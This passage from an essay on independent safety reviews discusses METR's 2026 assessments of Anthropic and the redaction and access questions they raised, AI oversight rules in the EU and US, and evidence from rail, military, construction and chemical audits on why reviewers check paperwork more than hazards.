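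METR's deeper access meant that outsiders could check less of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the danger under review. METR could say that the redactions existed and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert's reading would have been most useful there.

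Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had set a standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the assessment could not meet. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argued that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own views, partly so that they can tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra also doubted that "verifying" company claims was the right goal yet, because the claims were too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, METR should spend less time assessing Anthropic's arguments and more time gathering its own evidence. The May review supports this view, because METR could show that the staff survey proved little but needed other evidence to say how dangerous the model was.

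### Working inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced closer access for METR. A team of six would get company hardware and desks and be able to use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The October review of misalignment still came out under the old terms because METR had taken it on earlier.

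This should help with a recurring weakness of the earlier reviews, in which METR saw summaries and answers that Anthropic had prepared. A reviewer with its own login can look for the original survey messages without asking for them. But people who share an office with a company's staff for months may begin to share their assumptions, as Boeing's authorised representatives did when they accepted their colleagues' reassurances about MCAS. Unlike those representatives, METR's team at least isn't employed by the company it reviews.

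Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Gyges objected that the comparison makes the arrangement sound better than it is. This seems right, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisor.

### What the rules require

Most of this review has been voluntary. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy called for outside review of risk reports only in certain circumstances. Anthropic has since committed to stronger outside assessment in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which also sets out what it expects of evaluators, including that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators,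 though such a pledge leaves each company free to choose its evaluator and decide what to show it.

The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic signed, sets out one way to comply. Under the code, developers should have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The code does not give these evaluators the task METR has, which is to judge whether the company's whole argument is sound.

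American state law relies on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer can comply without using outside evaluators, provided it says so. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

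## What studies of many audits show

We know about most failed reviews only because an accident followed and somebody investigated it. This gives a distorted picture of how well reviewers usually do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a dangerous fault, and auditors find 90 of these faults in time for the owners to fix them. Any accidents will happen among the ten systems whose faults the auditors missed, so investigators will find a failed audit behind every accident, even though the auditors caught nine faults out of ten.

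Evidence from ordinary audits is therefore more useful for judging whether reviewers look at hazards or at paperwork. Most of the existing evidence concerns workplace and factory audits, not safety case reviews.

### Two inquiries with the same complaint

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. Lord Cullen, a judge, led the public inquiry. Major Holden, a consultant and former railway inspector, told him that the auditors who checked the railway companies' safety cases tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. Haddon-Cave quoted this testimony in his 2017 speech.

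Holden suggested that the auditors may not have looked deeper because they lacked the skill, or because they thought their job was only to check that the company complied with its accepted safety case. Training could fix the first problem but not the second. An auditor who treats the safety case as the standard can compare every procedure with it and never ask whether the case itself is adequate. Holden called this the "vital question" and complained that auditors seldom asked it.

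In the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military audits, which he said tended to look at the process behind a safety case and not its substance. This was one of a dozen general shortcomings he listed, and some of the others help to explain it. Consultants padded their reports to justify their invoices and to add a "thud factor". They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old equipment, they dug out design documents from decades earlier and ignored the effects of age. An auditor could spend days finding the main hazards in a document like this, but could quickly check the procedure that produced it.

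The two inquiries reported eight years apart and dealt with different industries, so their agreement is some evidence for what they found. But they were not fully independent, because Haddon-Cave had help from Cullen and cited the Ladbroke Grove evidence. Holden was also giving his impression from experience, not a count of audits.

### Forty-four accident reports

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, studied 44 major accident reports. They collected statements in which investigators described what an audit could have done but did not do, and sorted them into nine kinds of failure in four groups:

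- Auditors misjudged how much a threat mattered.
- They did not respond adequately when a known problem got worse.
- There was confusion about the purpose and scope of the audit, as there was over QinetiQ's role on the Nimrod.
- They neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or "failed silently", which means that they missed the threat while praising the organisation's performance.

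An audit that misses problems without anyone noticing may be worse than no audit, because its praise gives the manager a reason to stop looking. Without an audit, the manager at least knows that nobody has looked.

Concentrating on paperwork is only one of these failures. An auditor could spend every day on site and still misjudge a threat, or see a known fault getting worse and do too little about it.

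The sample contains only accidents, so it can't show how often audits fail. It also records what investigators thought an audit could have achieved, and they already knew which hazard had caused the accident. An auditor who visited a year earlier might have had dozens of hazards to choose from. Hutchinson and colleagues note that researchers have done comparatively little work on how well safety audits perform, even though organisations rely on them.

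### What auditors write down

*Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* describes a field test in which a construction client audited twelve activities on two projects, using checklists that covered the safeguards meant to prevent fatal accidents. Of the 144 items that applied, the auditors found 100 satisfactory and recorded 44 as deviations. Inadequate documentation accounted for 40 of the deviations (91%), and physical conditions that an auditor could see accounted for the other four.

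This is weaker support for Holden's complaint than it looks, because the checklists called for documents where observation and interviews could not settle whether a safeguard was adequate. An auditor can see that a guardrail is missing, but can't tell by watching a crane whether anyone has inspected its cables. A missing inspection record might mean that nobody inspected them, or that somebody did and lost the form. The count doesn't separate these cases, and the sample was small. To separate them, the auditors would have had to follow up each of the 40 gaps, for example by having someone examine the cables.

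External auditors can also add to the paperwork. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people in the Australian construction industry, including contractors, clients, regulators and trade unionists. One contractor said that almost every client now sent an outside auditor. The company dealt with four or five auditors a year, each with a different view of what its safety system should contain, and kept changing the system to satisfy them.

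Other interviewees described the results of this kind of growth. A union representative complained about 32-page statements of how to do a job safely. An employers' representative said that some statements ran to 60 or 90 pages, and that companies had added a separate risk-assessment card because they knew nobody was reading the statements.

Lim and colleagues asked their interviewees specifically about useless safety practices, so they probably heard some of the worst examples. They also warn that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove these practices, some of which may protect workers.

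Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, offer a possible explanation for why the paperwork persists. They distinguish "safety work", which is what an organisation does to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance and that preventing injury is only part of its purpose. Safety work also produces minutes, forms and signatures, so it is much easier to audit than the absence of an injury.

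The same concern applies to the corrective actions that organisations take after an audit, which Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae have also studied. Lim and colleagues describe this work as examining how far "audit masquerade" gives organisations a false sense of security. For instance, an organisation might rewrite a form, record the action as complete and leave the hazard unchanged.

People involved in auditing are generally more positive. *Internal auditing of process safety*, published by the safety consultancy Risktec, reports a survey about audits of sites where a fire, explosion or toxic release could cause a major accident. Most respondents thought audits achieved more than a site could by assessing itself with some support, because auditors' probing uncovered major risks the site had not known about. They were more divided on whether people expected too much of audits, and on whether immediate,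 visible hazards drew attention away from hidden ones with several causes.

About 30% agreed that a major accident after an audit would mean the audit had failed. Disagreeing isn't necessarily complacent, because the auditors might have reported the hazard to managers who ignored it. But if an accident doesn't count as an audit failure, auditors need another measure of success. A count of the major hazards that auditors discovered first would be better evidence than their belief that they discover them.

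### Do regulators' reviews find more?

The effect of regulators' reviews is especially hard to measure offshore and on the railways because the law makes every operator submit a safety case, which leaves no unreviewed operators to compare them with. If accidents fall after the law changes, better equipment may be part of the reason.

Even with a comparison group, disasters would be too rare to judge assessors by counting them. Ten years without a dam failure, for example, would be weak evidence that a careful assessor rather than a lax one had approved the dams.

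The evidence on these reviews therefore comes largely from inquiries and from the opinions of people who take part in the reviews. In ISA WG (2020), a set of written answers after a webinar, members of the British assessors' working group discuss the "letters of no objection" that regulators often issue. In these letters, a regulator indicates that it has examined a safety case and is satisfied that the issues are closed, while the operator remains responsible for safety. The group considers this reasonable in many ways, but warns that it could lead to weak regulation when a lot is at stake in getting a system into service. The answers are personal opinions, and the one about these letters gives no examples.

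European chemicals regulation includes a comparable kind of review. Companies that want to keep using certain hazardous substances must apply for authorisation, and a committee of experts examines how they control the risks. *Assessing the impact of authorisation process as a regulatory tool* covers 398 applications and finds that the committee proposed additional measures in 226 of them (57%), so it was evidently doing more than checking that the applications were complete. But some of the proposals were for monitoring or for the company's next review report, and counts of proposals don't show how much safer the workers became or whether the committee missed anything in the other 43%.

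The California State Auditor's findings on Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, were less encouraging. Inspectors did not consistently document effective reviews of employers' written programmes for preventing injury and illness, or always document that employers had corrected the hazards inspectors identified. The auditor blamed staff shortages and outdated procedures, and questioned whether inspectors had overlooked violations. These findings rely on written records, and an inspector may have read a programme carefully without writing anything down.

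Few studies compare audited organisations with similar unaudited ones. The Gujarat experiment compared two ways of hiring auditors, so every factory in it had an audit. *All-Wales licensed premises intervention (AWLPI)* sets out a closer comparison, a randomised trial in Welsh premises licensed to sell alcohol. Environmental health officers audited one group of premises for features that make violence more likely, such as overcrowding or badly deployed security staff, and gave each manager an action plan. Violence around pubs and clubs is common enough for researchers to count, but a similar trial of safety case reviews would need a different measure, such as the number of serious hazards left uncontrolled after the review.

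### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

If reviewers look mainly at documents, the type of document may affect what they notice. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. Hawkins summarises her objections as confirmation bias, assurance after the fact, and paperwork.

Confirmation bias is the most important of these for reviewers. An author who sets out to prove that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to ignore the rest. The reviewer then receives a one-sided argument and may reach the same conclusion. The pressure to ignore other evidence increases if the author starts writing after the design is finished, when discovering a serious fault would be expensive.

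Some supporters of safety cases share this concern. Haddon-Cave, who calls safety cases "invaluable", warned that diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation can become self-fulfilling because they start from the goal of showing the system is safe. He had seen some that were yards long. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York who helped develop the notation, wrote with Ibrahim Habli that such diagrams can create an "illusion of truth".

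Defenders generally blame the failings of safety cases on the way people write them. Hawkins accepts that bad examples greatly outnumber good ones, but argues that authors can use the existing methods better. These methods draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument includes "rebuttals", circumstances in which a claim might be untrue. If the author states each claim and the reason for believing it, a reviewer can look for those circumstances. Given only test reports, the reviewer would first have to guess what they were meant to prove.

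Hawkins tells authors to challenge their own claims as they write, and to separate the argument that the hazards are under control from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the staff. When authors mix the two, the safety case is often so long and rambling that a reviewer struggles to find the central argument. Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, suggested that a safety case should conclude that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and should identify where more work is needed.

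The Nimrod's safety case supports Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because the people working on it believed from the start that the aircraft was safe. But the bias can also occur without a safety case, so abolishing safety cases would not remove it. Boeing's engineers began with a list of possible failures, which should have directed their attention to danger, and they still accepted an untested assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

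The Cambrian line gives the defenders some support. Lloyd's Register Rail was able to question the claim inherited from France because Ansaldo had written it down, though the assessor then accepted a poor answer. A clear argument seems to help reviewers much more if they are already looking for faults. Kelly made a related point in his list of common traps in safety case work, where he said that one person needs the skill to build the argument and another needs the skill to criticise its assumptions, and that the second skill is too often missing.

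An experiment could directly measure how a safety case's argument affects reviewers. Researchers could plant faults in a system's design and give one group of reviewers a safety case for it, and another group the hazard analysis and test results without the argument. They could then count how many planted faults each group found.

### Is independence overrated?

The assessors' working group held a webinar in 2020 titled "Is independence an overrated virtue?" One participant, who had worked on the same system for 20 years, worried that the only really competent people were lost in the supply chain and asked how to use their knowledge without creating a conflict of interest. The group replied that a contract could require suppliers to support the assessor and include protections for independence, but that there were no "free lunches".

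In another answer, the group said that projects often leave detailed software requirements to software specialists, who misinterpret them because they don't know enough about how people will use the system. An assessor from outside the industry could easily make the same mistakes. Independence also does not guarantee competence, because Britain does not regulate safety assessors as a profession. Some industries, including rail, have their own registration schemes.

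The Ladbroke Grove inquiry heard similar evidence about writing safety cases. A senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants "completely ineffective", and several executives said they were surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. Reviewing a safety case is different from writing one, but an outside reviewer also lacks the employees' local knowledge.

The opposing argument is that people who know a system well stop noticing its faults. Figures from manufacturing seem to support this. Ease.io, which sells auditing software, analysed 2.3 million "layered" audits at more than 2,200 sites, according to Quality Digest. In a layered scheme, supervisors close to the work check it frequently, and more senior managers repeat the checks less often. Auditors in the lowest layer found something wrong in 16% of their audits, compared with 49% in the fourth layer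 (Industry Today's *2.3M Audits Reveal What Drives Process Discipline*). If the supervisors had caught the faults and got them fixed, the senior managers should have found fewer.

Familiarity is only one possible reason for the gap. Supervisors may correct small faults on the spot without recording them, and senior managers may choose to visit areas with known problems. Some of the faults managers recorded may also have been old, because only 28% of plants closed more than 60% of their findings on time. These audits mostly concern manufacturing quality, so they are weak evidence about reviewers of catastrophic risks.

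The better evidence for separating reviewers from the organisations they review concerns financial ties. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at factories that had not hired them. This supports having someone other than the client choose the auditor, but it does not support preferring an auditor who knows little about the factory.

The Nimrod's fuel leaks show why an assessor needs both knowledge and independence. Insiders had come to think of the leaks as normal. An outsider would probably have found them alarming, but might never have heard of them. An assessor can learn such facts from insiders and still judge independently whether the risk is acceptable, but has to know enough to ask the right questions and understand the answers.
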